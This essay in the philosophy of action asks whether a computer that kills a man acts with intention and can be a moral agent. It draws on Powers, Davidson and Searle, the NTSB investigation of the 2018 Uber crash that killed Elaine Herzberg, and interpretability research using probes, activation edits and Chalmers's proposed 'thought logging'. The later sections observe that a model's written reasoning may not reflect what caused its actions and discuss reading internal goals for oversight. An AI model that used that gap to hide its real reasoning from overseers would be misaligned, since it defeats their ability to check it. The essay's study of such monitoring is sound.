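# Intention-in-action in artificial agents, and assigning responsibility when a computer kills

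## The example of a computer that kills a man

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to him. A man acts when he brings a hammer down on another man's head, but not when he trips and hits someone with the hammer he is carrying. Philosophers usually distinguish such cases by what the man wanted, believed and intended. Since the early 2000s, writers on computer ethics have asked whether a computer could ever act in this sense, and whether a computer that harmed someone would then count as a moral agent or only as a dangerous object.

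Luciano Floridi and his co-authors accept "mindless" moral agents, which need no mental states. Deborah Johnson denies that any computer is a moral agent, because no computer can be separated from the people who design and use it. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, the philosopher Thomas M. Powers (2013) surveys both positions and adopts neither. He thinks a computer could be a moral agent, but only if it has the right kind of internal states and those states cause what it does. He tests this view with the example of a computer that kills a man.

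### Smith's case and the computer's case

Suppose Smith wants to kill Jones. He has beliefs about where the weapon is and how strong a blow it takes to kill. As he strikes, he also has what the philosopher John Searle calls an intention-in-action, in this case the intention of swinging the weapon down on Jones's head. If Smith had no wish to kill Jones, but tripped and struck him with a blunt object, his reasons could not explain the death, and there would probably be no case for treating him as a moral agent. Powers says "probably" because Smith may have been grossly negligent in how he carried the object.

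Suppose a computer's intentional states cause behaviour that kills Jones, through the normal operation of the software and not a bug. Powers writes that we would then be "tempted to attribute moral agency to the computer as a whole". We would also have to distinguish the computer's several representations, and he gives three examples: that Jones stands at coordinates p, q, r; that Jones is to be killed; and the instruction to execute lethal force against Jones. We can call these the location, target and command representations. The counterpart of Smith's stumble is an electrical surge that switches a series of gates outside the software's control, and in that case Powers would not attribute agency.

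The example takes up one paragraph of a ten-page paper, and it is easy to read too much into it. The claim is conditional, because Powers grants "for the moment" that the computer has intentional states and that they caused the killing. He has to argue separately that a computer could have such states of its own. Being tempted to say something also does not mean one is right to say it. Later in the paper he goes further and finds no moral difference between human agency and that of a computer with the right sort of intentional states. But the passage contains no argument for the words "as a whole". He calls the finished account "partly speculative" and expects parts of it to become concrete only with future technology.

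Powers insists that what matters is whether the computer's intentional states caused harm to someone whose harm counts morally, not whether the computer is intelligent. This departed from the field's usual approach. Johnson and Powers had noted in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* that claims about computers as moral agents generally lead to debates about the nature of intelligence, and that someone had even proposed a "moral Turing test". If he is right, a rather stupid targeting program might qualify as a moral agent, while a brilliant chess program that never affects anyone's welfare would not.

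### What kind of state each representation is

An intentional state, such as a belief, desire or intention, is a state that is about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "aboutness": a belief that today is rainy is about today's weather. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". A fear of spiders is an intentional state, though nobody decides to have one. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, and it can be correct or incorrect, or obeyed or not obeyed.

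Searle's theory uses two further terms to sort these states. A state's conditions of satisfaction are what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire fulfilled or an intention carried out. Its direction of fit is which of the two, the state or the world, must change to match the other when they disagree. According to the *Review of Metaphysics* notice of his book, *Intentionality* (1984), a state's content (that Jones is at p, q, r) determines its conditions of satisfaction, and its psychological mode (believing it, wanting it) determines its direction of fit.

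If the computer represents Jones as being at p, q, r and he is two streets away, the location representation is wrong and needs correcting. But if the target representation is that Jones is to be killed and he is still alive, there need be no error anywhere, because the world just does not match that representation yet.

| Representation | Direction of fit | What satisfies it | Nearest counterpart in Smith |
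|---|---|---|---|
| Location: Jones stands at p, q, r | It must match the world | Jones is standing there | A belief |
| Target: Jones is to be killed | The world must come to match it | Someone or something kills Jones | The desire to kill Jones |
| Command: execute lethal force against Jones | The world must come to match it | The system uses lethal force on Jones | Perhaps the intention-in-action |

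The last column is a natural reading, but Powers does not pair the states off himself, and two of the pairings are shaky.

The entry "Jones is to be killed" might be a goal. It might equally be a sort of belief that a commander has put Jones on a list, which becomes false when the commander takes Jones off. The difference would lie in how the rest of the software uses the entry. It would be a goal if the program works to bring about Jones's death, and a belief if the program checks it against the commander's current orders, like any other record.

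The command raises a different difficulty, because it could resemble either of two kinds of intention. A prior intention is formed before the action, as when Smith decides today to kill Jones tomorrow. An intention-in-action is present in the action itself, and causes and guides the movement as it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) traces the distinction to Searle's work of 1983. Either kind can occur without the other. A prior intention may lead to no action, as McDowell (2011) points out, because something prevents the person, or he changes his mind, or he forgets. A person can also act intentionally without a prior intention, as when Smith murders Jones on the spur of the moment.

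Powers says that Smith has an intention-in-action. He describes three representations in the computer but does not say which, if any, is its intention-in-action. The command is the obvious candidate, but a command that waits in a queue for five minutes before the weapon moves looks more like a prior intention.

Searle counts an intention as satisfied only if the intention itself causes the action. The course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* illustrate this condition with the raising of an arm. If Smith intends to kill Jones tomorrow but a bus kills Jones tonight, Smith has not carried out his intention, because it did not cause Jones's death.

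### Acting for a reason

Powers builds his account on Donald Davidson's theory of acting for a reason, which Davidson set out in the 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the opening essay of *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Someone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason. Smith's primary reason is that he wants to do something that will kill Jones and believes that swinging this weapon at Jones's head will do it.

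"Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term. It covers desires, urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing fancies, and a person can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes that he should. This breadth helps the case for the computer a little, because the case requires only something in the machine that plays the role of favouring actions of a certain kind, not hatred of Jones.

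Davidson states two conditions:

1. R is a primary reason why an agent performed action A under description d only if R consists of a pro attitude toward actions with a certain property and a belief that A, under d, has that property.
2. A primary reason for an action is its cause.

The phrase "under description d" is needed because one action has many descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is at home. These are all one action, but his reason for flipping the switch is not a reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, the computer fires only one shot, but if the man at p, q, r turns out to be Jones's brother, it may have had a reason for shooting the man at p, q, r and none for killing Jones's brother.

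The causal condition was the controversial one. Many philosophers in 1963 held that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, credits Davidson with most of the work of overturning that consensus. He argues that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not for that reason. For example, you might poison Charles when you want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Both attitudes fit the act equally well, so fit cannot settle which was your reason. Davidson thinks the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to" stays mysterious until we read it causally.

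This is probably the most useful part of the theory for a judge of the Jones case. If an investigator finds the entry "Jones is to be killed" in the computer's memory, the entry could explain the shot, but finding it does not show that it caused the shot. The surge might have fired the weapon without the computer ever using the entry.

Davidson also answers the objection that attitudes and beliefs can't be causes because they are states, and only events can be causes. He replies that people often name states as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, and that there is usually a triggering event close by, even if no one can identify it. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely signals when he notices his turn coming up. A targeting system fits this pattern well. The entry for Jones may be in the list for weeks, and the shot is triggered when the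 sensor locates him at p, q, r.

The two conditions are not enough to define acting for a reason, and Davidson did not claim they were. Smith's desire to kill Jones and his belief that dropping the hammer would do it might unnerve him so badly that he loses his grip and the hammer falls and kills Jones. The desire and belief would then have caused the death, but Smith would not have killed Jones for a reason.

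Davidson later changed his mind about intention as well. In 1963 he thought that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts did not refer to any state or event. By 1978 he regarded intending as the basic notion. He was persuaded by cases of pure intending, in which a person intends to do something but has taken no step toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Powers follows the later Davidson and requires that at least one of the agent's states be a specific act of intending, so Smith needs an intention in addition to his desire and his beliefs. A judge who found only the location and target representations in the computer might have found a primary reason in the 1963 sense, but not an intention.

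### Moral agents, moral patients and blame

Powers defines a moral patient as a being to whom harm is morally relevant, on some theory of morality, and a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Jones is a patient for utilitarians because he is sentient, and for contemporary deontologists because he is a rational autonomous being. The computer is unlikely to be a patient on any of the theories Powers considers, but he thinks it could still be a moral agent, so a person can call it one without having moral duties to it. Small children, by contrast, are patients but not yet agents.

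The definition does not mention consciousness, intelligence or a grasp of right and wrong. It depends almost entirely on the words "its own", which Powers defends by distinguishing states internal to the computer from meanings that people have put into it. The definition is also less demanding than Powers's earlier description of future computers that recognise other beings as moral patients and value them. The three representations pick Jones out by name and position, but none of them represents him as someone it matters to harm. The computer still meets the definition, because Jones only has to be a patient, but it does not seem to fit the earlier description.

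Causal responsibility for a harm means having brought it about, and blameworthiness means deserving blame for it. An earthquake can be causally responsible for a death without being blameworthy. Powers notes that blame in the moral sense typically requires the violation of some norm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's stronger condition, "capacity-responsibility", is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* as involving the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about what to do in light of them, and to control one's conduct accordingly. A computer might cause Jones's death, and even pass Powers's test for moral agency, without having these abilities, so whether it deserves blame is a further question.

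### The questions in order

Anyone who has to judge the killing of Jones needs to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Did the software run normally, and can an investigator tell the location, target and command representations apart?
2. If the controller is a network that learned its behaviour from data, with no readable line such as "Jones is to be killed", where in it are the representations?
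3. Is any of them an intention-in-action?
4. Do the states belong to the computer, or only to the people who programmed it?
5. What did the computer intend to bring about: Jones's death, or something else that led to it?
6. Is the agent a component, such as the firing controller, or the whole system?
7. Can the computer deserve blame?
8. Which people are responsible, and for what?

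## Ruling out malfunction and separating location, target and command

Before asking what the computer intended, an investigator has to show that its representations produced Jones's death, and then work out what each one contributed. Powers simplifies both steps by stipulating that the software ran normally and writing out the three representations in English. A real investigator would have to infer all of this, starting from a body, a weapon and some logs.

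### Surge, bug, false data and normal operation

The weapon could have come to fire at Jones in at least four ways:

- An electrical surge flips the gates that release the weapon.
- The software has a bug. A programmer wrote "is not on the list" where the design called for "is on the list", so the computer fires at Jones because he is *not* a target.
- The software is correct but works from false data. An analyst filed Jones's photograph under another man's name, and the system fires at Jones as that man.
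- Everything works. Jones is on the list, the sensors find him at p, q, r, and the software issues the command.

Powers excludes the surge, and engineers make a similar distinction. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) separates physical faults, including temporary ones caused by the environment, from design faults such as flawed algorithms. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) treats a flipped bit as an error rather than a software fault, and notes that it needs different remedies, such as duplication and error correction in the processor.

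False data does not by itself remove agency. If Smith strikes a man in the dark because he wrongly believes the man is Jones, he has still acted for a reason. Davidson's conditions require a belief, but the belief need not be true. False data does change the description under which the act was intentional.

An investigator who has the logged inputs can run them through the same software again. If a surge caused the shot that killed Jones, the replay should not produce a command to fire, because nothing in the inputs called for one. An ordinary bug will produce the command in every replay. The *Survey* calls this kind of flaw a "Bohrbug", meaning one that produces the same error whenever the inputs and starting state are the same, such as a division that never checks for zero. But there are also "Heisenbugs", which depend on subtle combinations of the system's state and its surroundings and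 may not recur, so a replay without the command suggests a surge but doesn't prove one. It would help if a second processor had been running the same program on the same inputs. A surge is unlikely to affect both processors in the same way, so if both issued the command, a surge is a poor explanation of the death.

A surge could also flip bits in the memory that holds the target list and add an entry for Jones, after which everything works normally. Powers's exclusion literally covers this case, since the gates switched outside the software's control. But the entry then causes the death just as it would have if a commander had typed it. If a head injury left Smith with a desire to kill Jones, and he planned the killing and carried it out, most people would still say he killed Jones for a reason, though they might blame him less. Whether the surge created a representation or fired the weapon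 without one seems to matter more than whether the software controlled the switching.

### A bug is executed too

Replaying a run cannot separate a bug from normal operation, because both repeat. The processor executes a mistaken line exactly as it executes a correct one. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code whose execution can trigger an error. Nothing in the running program marks a line as a deviation, so identifying one requires a standard of correct code, which comes from a specification or from the people who wanted the program. As *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) puts it, a computer system "is not aware of human intentions", so there will always be human mistakes that it cannot recognise as errors.

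Standards also differ. *Technical Dimensions* distinguishes a slip (a typing error), a lapse (a method name the programmer misremembers), a mistake (a badly designed algorithm) and a failure (something the system itself causes and the programmer cannot control, such as a hardware fault). Everyone would call a slip in the firing rule a bug. But suppose the programmers followed a specification that mistakenly omitted a check that the target list is up to date. *Four Conceptions* would call this a fault in the requirements, not in the program. It is a software fault if the requirements document is part of the software. The *Survey* goes further and counts designers' deliberate, non-malicious trade-offs among design faults. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) adds that restarting a system rarely fixes a failure caused by a design mistake.

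Software can run as its code specifies and still not do what its designers needed. Powers puts "normal" in quotation marks and does not choose between these two standards for normal operation.

The choice creates a problem for his theory. Two computers could have identical code and internal states, and each could kill a man. The first computer's specification calls for the rule that fired the weapon, while the second's calls for the opposite rule. If a bug cancels agency, only the first computer is a moral agent, even though the two differ only in their specifications. That is an odd result for a theory that bases agency on what happens inside the machine.

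Powers has a partial answer. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the fallibility of intentional states shows that intentionality is a normative relation and not merely a factual one. A representation can be wrong only if there is a standard it fails to meet, so a theory of representations already needs standards. This makes the outside standard less suspicious, but it does not explain why meeting the specification should decide who is an agent.

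It is probably better to ask whether the bug bypassed the target representation or worked through it. If the bug reverses the test to "is not on the list", Jones dies because he has no entry, and no state in the computer marks him as someone to kill until the command itself. If the bug is instead in the routine that loads the list, and it enters Jones by mistake, the location, target and command representations cause his death in the ordinary way. Powers's proviso, "not because of a bug", is a useful rough check but a bad definition, because it excludes both deaths, and his main requirement, that the computer's intentional states caused the harm, gives no good reason to exclude the second.

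Finding a bug in the firing software does not show that it caused the shot. The software might contain fifty bugs that had nothing to do with it. *The landscape of software failure cause models* uses the term "fault activation conditions" for the circumstances in which a dormant fault produces an error. An investigator has to show that the bug was active, just as he has to show that the target entry was. If the software is readable, he can test the entry by deleting it, replaying the inputs and checking whether the command still appears.

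### The three representations

Once the investigator has ruled out a surge and found no relevant bug, he can examine the representations one at a time. Powers gives only their contents. The columns on failure and origin below describe how such a system would plausibly work.

| Representation | Content | Direction of fit | What its failure looks like | Who or what put it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
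| Location | At p, q, r stands Jones | It must match the world | Jones is elsewhere, or somebody else is standing there | Sensors, and software that matches sensor data to a person |
| Target | Jones is to be killed | The world must come to match it | Jones survives; or, if the entry is a record of orders, nobody gave the order | A commander or analyst, or a program that adds names |
| Command | Execute lethal force against Jones | The world must come to match it | The weapon does not fire, or it hits something else | The firing rule in the software, or an operator |

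Separating errors of location, target and command is useful in practice because they have different sources. A wrong location leads the investigator to the sensors, a wrong target to whoever can edit the target list, and a wrong command to the firing software or the operator's console. Each error also has a different effect on whether we can say "it killed Jones on purpose".

Suppose the coordinates are wrong. The location representation puts Jones at p, q, r, but a bystander called Brown is standing there and Jones is two streets away. The computer fires and Brown dies. "It killed Jones on purpose" is false because Jones is alive. "It killed Brown on purpose" is also false, as it was with Jones's brother, because the shot was on purpose only as a shot at the man at p, q, r. The target representation remains unsatisfied, and if the system goes on searching for Jones, that is some evidence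 that its target was Jones rather than whoever was at those coordinates. If the command contained only the coordinates, the weapon carried it out exactly.

In the wrong-name variant, the commander wants a man called Johns dead, but a clerk types "Jones" on the list, and the computer finds Jones and kills him. The computer killed Jones on purpose, if a computer can ever kill on purpose, but the commander did not. The computer's three representations agree with one another, and Jones is where the location representation puts him, so nobody will see anything wrong in the logs until someone compares the list with the commander's orders. The entry is false as a record of those orders, but as a goal it is only one that nobody meant to give the machine. This is probably the most instructive variant, because the computer's target was entirely different from the one the people behind it wanted.

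**No target entry.** The log contains the command to use lethal force against Jones, but the target list never had an entry for him. Perhaps an operator typed the command by hand, or a test routine that engineers left in the software issued it. The computer did use force on Jones because of a state that named him, but nothing beyond the command explains why it fired. On Davidson's account the computer had no primary reason, unless the command itself can serve as the pro attitude, and "on purpose" then means little more than "not by accident". A soldier who shoots when ordered to normally has some further reason, such as wanting to obey. A standing instruction to carry out the operator's commands might give the computer a similar reason. That reason would be about obeying the operator, and would concern Jones only because the operator named him.

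### What the three leave out

A computer could store the location and target representations for years without firing. It also needs a rule that links them to the command, such as "when the system locates a listed person, issue the command". Powers mentions elsewhere that computers operate on representations of rules, but his three examples do not include one. Storing the rule as a fourth sentence would not be enough, because some part of the program would still have to apply it. Eventually, the software has to carry out a step without consulting another stored rule.

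The rule would also contain the designers' safeguards, such as waiting for a human to approve the shot or holding fire when other people are near. Two computers could have the same three representations of Jones but differ in whether they check for children in the room. An investigator who recovered only the three representations would miss this difference.

"Jones" may also not refer to the same man each time, though a reader of the English sentences assumes it does. In the machine, the location record might contain a match to a face, the target list a name and date of birth, and the command a tracking number. The software has to link these, and it can link them wrongly even when each is correct. For example, the target list may correctly contain Jones the arms dealer while the sensors correctly identify Jones the baker. If the software links the two and the computer kills the baker, it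 had an entry for killing a man called Jones, but not for killing the baker.

Finally, the three do not represent Jones as someone it matters to harm, and they may not represent him as a person or his death as a death. The words "killed" and "lethal" come from Powers's description, and the target entry might be a status code that makes the weapon fire and that the software clears afterward. Such a system would treat Jones the same way whether he died or ducked. If it checked for movement and fired again if he moved, the case that it represented his death, or at least his no longer moving, would be stronger. Even then, the same code might work equally well against a fuel tank. These questions concern how the software uses its entries, and they are harder to answer for a trained network, where no programmer has labelled the entries.

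### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Investigators have already used logs to tell a machine's representations apart after a real death. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system was in control, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

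The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of its data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded, from which they built a timeline. Uber's chief of staff for the project and a Volvo adviser were members of the investigating group. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds that data from Volvo's own recorders matched Uber's on how the car had moved. Volvo's recorders held no data on how the driving system had classified Herzberg, so the timeline depends on Uber's data for the system's representations.

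The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. This is decent evidence against anything like a surge, but weaker evidence against a bug, since a system cannot report a mistake it has no means of detecting. However, most of what the investigators found was software doing what Uber had designed it to do.

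| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Dropped her earlier positions |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change for her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between static and the left lane | No change for her |
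| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Dropped her earlier positions |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change for her |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Found steering no longer possible; suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

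Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The changing labels did so much harm because of how the system predicted an object's path. It used the object's past positions and a "goal" that it assigned to objects of that class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally get the goal of travelling along the lane. When the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions. So each time Herzberg's label changed from "vehicle" to "other" or from "other" to "bicycle", the system treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. This is the problem of whether "Jones" refers to the same man, here over five seconds, because the software had no lasting representation of one thing moving from left to right.

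Uber's system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that might not have saved her, because the system assigned no goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it. In the terms of *Four Conceptions*, this looks like a fault in the requirements rather than the program.

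Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sharper change in braking than the system allowed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of using the maximum permitted braking to soften the impact. The designers chose this trade-off, and it is a design fault by the *Survey*'s definition.

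The car slowed from about 45 miles an hour to 39, and a witness might well have thought it was braking for Herzberg. Its visible behaviour could not show why it slowed, but the logs show that it was mostly slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the system had made 3.6 seconds before impact.

Compared with the Jones case, the logs contain something like a location representation, and commands to steer, slow down and hold back braking, but no target representation. The system tracked an object and seems to have estimated its position well enough to use in planning. No state represented Herzberg's death, or even hitting her, as something to bring about. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system had a plan to go round her. The only "goal" connected with her was the one it had assigned her as a moving object, such as travelling along the left lane. Even in the last 1.2 seconds,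 when it represented a collision as imminent, it treated the collision as a hazard and handled it under a rule that Uber had written to prevent needless braking.

Nevertheless, her death did come about through representations. The system carried on towards her because it wrongly represented her as stationary or as moving along another lane. This is a problem for Powers's test of whether the computer's intentional states caused harm to a moral patient. If the Uber system's states count as intentional, the car meets that test, but it would be strange to class it with a machine that has an entry for killing Jones. The difference is the target representation, so an investigator has to ask both whether a system's states caused a death and what those states were directed at. Herzberg's death looks more like the case in which Smith carries a heavy object carelessly, and the obvious place to look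 for carelessness is among the people who designed, ran and supervised the test drive.

Simulations give some idea of which parts of the system mattered. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and stopped the car in time. By then Uber had changed several things, including keeping an object's history when its label changed, allowing for jaywalkers and removing the one-second delay, so we cannot tell from this result which change would have saved her. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

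The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame. It found that the probable cause here was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

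Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with the company before, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case for further review (Polk, 2019). She did not explain this finding in the letter.

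Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea did not settle what she had been looking at. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the authorities said she had been watching a television programme on a phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

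## Finding the representations inside a trained network

The NTSB could follow Uber's driving system from one tenth of a second to the next because Uber's engineers had named the system's states, so the meaning of a log entry such as "bicycle" was clear. Suppose the computer that killed Jones was instead one large neural network, trained on examples to turn camera images into movements of a weapon. Its makers wrote the training procedure, but not a target list or a firing rule. The network uses weights fixed by training to compute thousands or millions of numbers, called activations, from each image. The location, target and command representations may all be among these activations, but none is labeled.

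An investigator can study the network's activations or, if the controller is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, read that reasoning. A line such as "Jones is at the gate, so I should fire" is far easier to understand than a list of activation values, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shot may not have depended on it.

### Reading a state and changing it

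A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate one variable from a network's activations. To build one for Jones's position, an investigator would run the network through thousands of simulated scenes with Jones in known positions, record the activations each time, and fit a simple formula that predicts his position from them. If the formula also works on new scenes, the activations carry information about where Jones is.

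Even if a probe can read Jones's position from the network, the network may not use that information. The camera image already contains the position in some form, so a powerful enough probe might compute it without the network having done so. Or the network might compute the position but fire for an unrelated reason. The position would then be like the scoreboard in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which tracks a game without affecting it.

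An intervention can test whether the network uses the state that the probe detects. The investigator changes the activations so that the probe's output becomes "Jones is two metres to the left", leaves the camera image unchanged, and runs the rest of the network. If the weapon swings left, the state affects where it aims. If the weapon doesn't move, either the network doesn't use that state or it holds the same information elsewhere. The equivalent test for a program with a readable target list is to delete Jones's entry and replay the inputs.

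### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early, simple example of the method. It studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right-hand corner.

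About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers inspected the grids and found 11 whose high values were at the cheese's location. They then replaced the values in these 11 grids with the values from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's preferred move at a fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 numbers, the network often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

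The researchers could only partly control where the network went. It was hard to steer towards some parts of the maze, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other cheese-tracking circuits that they had not found.

Mini and colleagues call the states they found goal representations, but in the terms of the Jones case they look more like location representations. Editing them changed where the network went for cheese, but not whether it went for cheese. Whatever made it seek cheese was presumably spread through the weights. Similarly, an investigator who edited the network's representation of Jones's position and saw the weapon follow would have found a representation of where Jones was standing and shown that it affected the shot. He would not yet have found a state with the content that Jones is to be killed.

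### A network that plans its moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning helps because the player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. The network had no explicit, built-in model for predicting the results of its moves.

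For each square, the researchers asked from which side the player would next step onto it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They could label the squares only after a game had ended, based on what the network had done. They trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, and the probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Across a whole board, the probes' readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The readings became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, as expected if it was still working on a plan.

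But the probe's reading might be a forecast rather than a plan, just as Smith may foresee that he will fall asleep in front of the television without intending to. To test whether the representation guides the network's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. For each possible answer, the probe has a vector *w* in the space of activations, and it scores the answer by multiplying *w* with the activations *g* at that square. Replacing *g* with *g* + *w* therefore pushes the network towards representing that answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction of movement at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the player's own route and 200 for the route of a box, and compared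 the results with edits of similar size taken from random probes.

| Layer edited | Player took the long route | Same, random edit | Box took the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the player the long way in roughly 30% of cases, with a very wide spread between random probes, so almost any disturbance of that size might have caused some of the diversions. The box edits in the third layer gave the clearest result. Overall, the edits are still good evidence that the states were more than forecasts, since changing the network's representation of its own actions changed what it did.

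The researchers discussed here agree that the network has a plan, but disagree about how much deliberation lies behind it. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the network seems to draft a route, find that it will not work and replace it, which they take as a sign that it evaluates its plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a similar causal plan in a network of the same design, but reports no sign of several plans held at once or of a mechanism for choosing between them. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), reads the plan directly from the network's channels, without a probe. In the Jones case, an investigator might likewise be able to show that the computer had a plan to fire at Jones, but not that it had compared this with leaving him alone.

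### Logging beliefs and goals

In both games the researchers knew in advance what to look for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious system, which would log all of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states as they change. He calls this "thought logging". Each entry pairs an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, such as that Jones is dead, so he calls the wider programme "propositional interpretability".

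An investigator needs to identify both the proposition a system represents and whether the system holds it as a belief or a goal. Finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't identify the proposition, because, as Chalmers points out, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition such as "Jones is dead" is not enough, since it gives the computer a reason to stop firing if it is a belief but a reason to start if it is a goal.

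In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 0.8 confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A log of the killing might contain the goal that Jones be dead, a judgement with 0.9 confidence that the man at p, q, r is Jones, and the goal of firing there. Ideally, the log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. These links would be direct evidence that Davidson's causal condition is met, which is otherwise the hardest part of his theory to check.

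Nobody can build such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. One obstacle is that researchers need ground truth, the right answer in each training case, to train a probe. They know where the cheese is, but they have no independent record of a network's goals, so it is not obvious how to extend probes from belief-like states to goals. The Sokoban researchers addressed this by using later behaviour as the right answer. An investigator with only one killing to study would have to simulate thousands more to do the same.

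A standard probe also detects only one proposition at a time, which a researcher must choose in advance. Chalmers sees some progress in a method by Feng and colleagues, which detects names and countries separately and then matches each name to a country, as in "Greg lives in Italy". But the method works only for a small, fixed range of statements.

Another obstacle is that, on most current theories in the philosophy of mind, what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings. If Jones has an identical twin, the activations may be the same whichever brother is at the gate, so probing them cannot settle which brother the network represents. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for a description that depends only on what is inside the network, such as "the man who looks like this".

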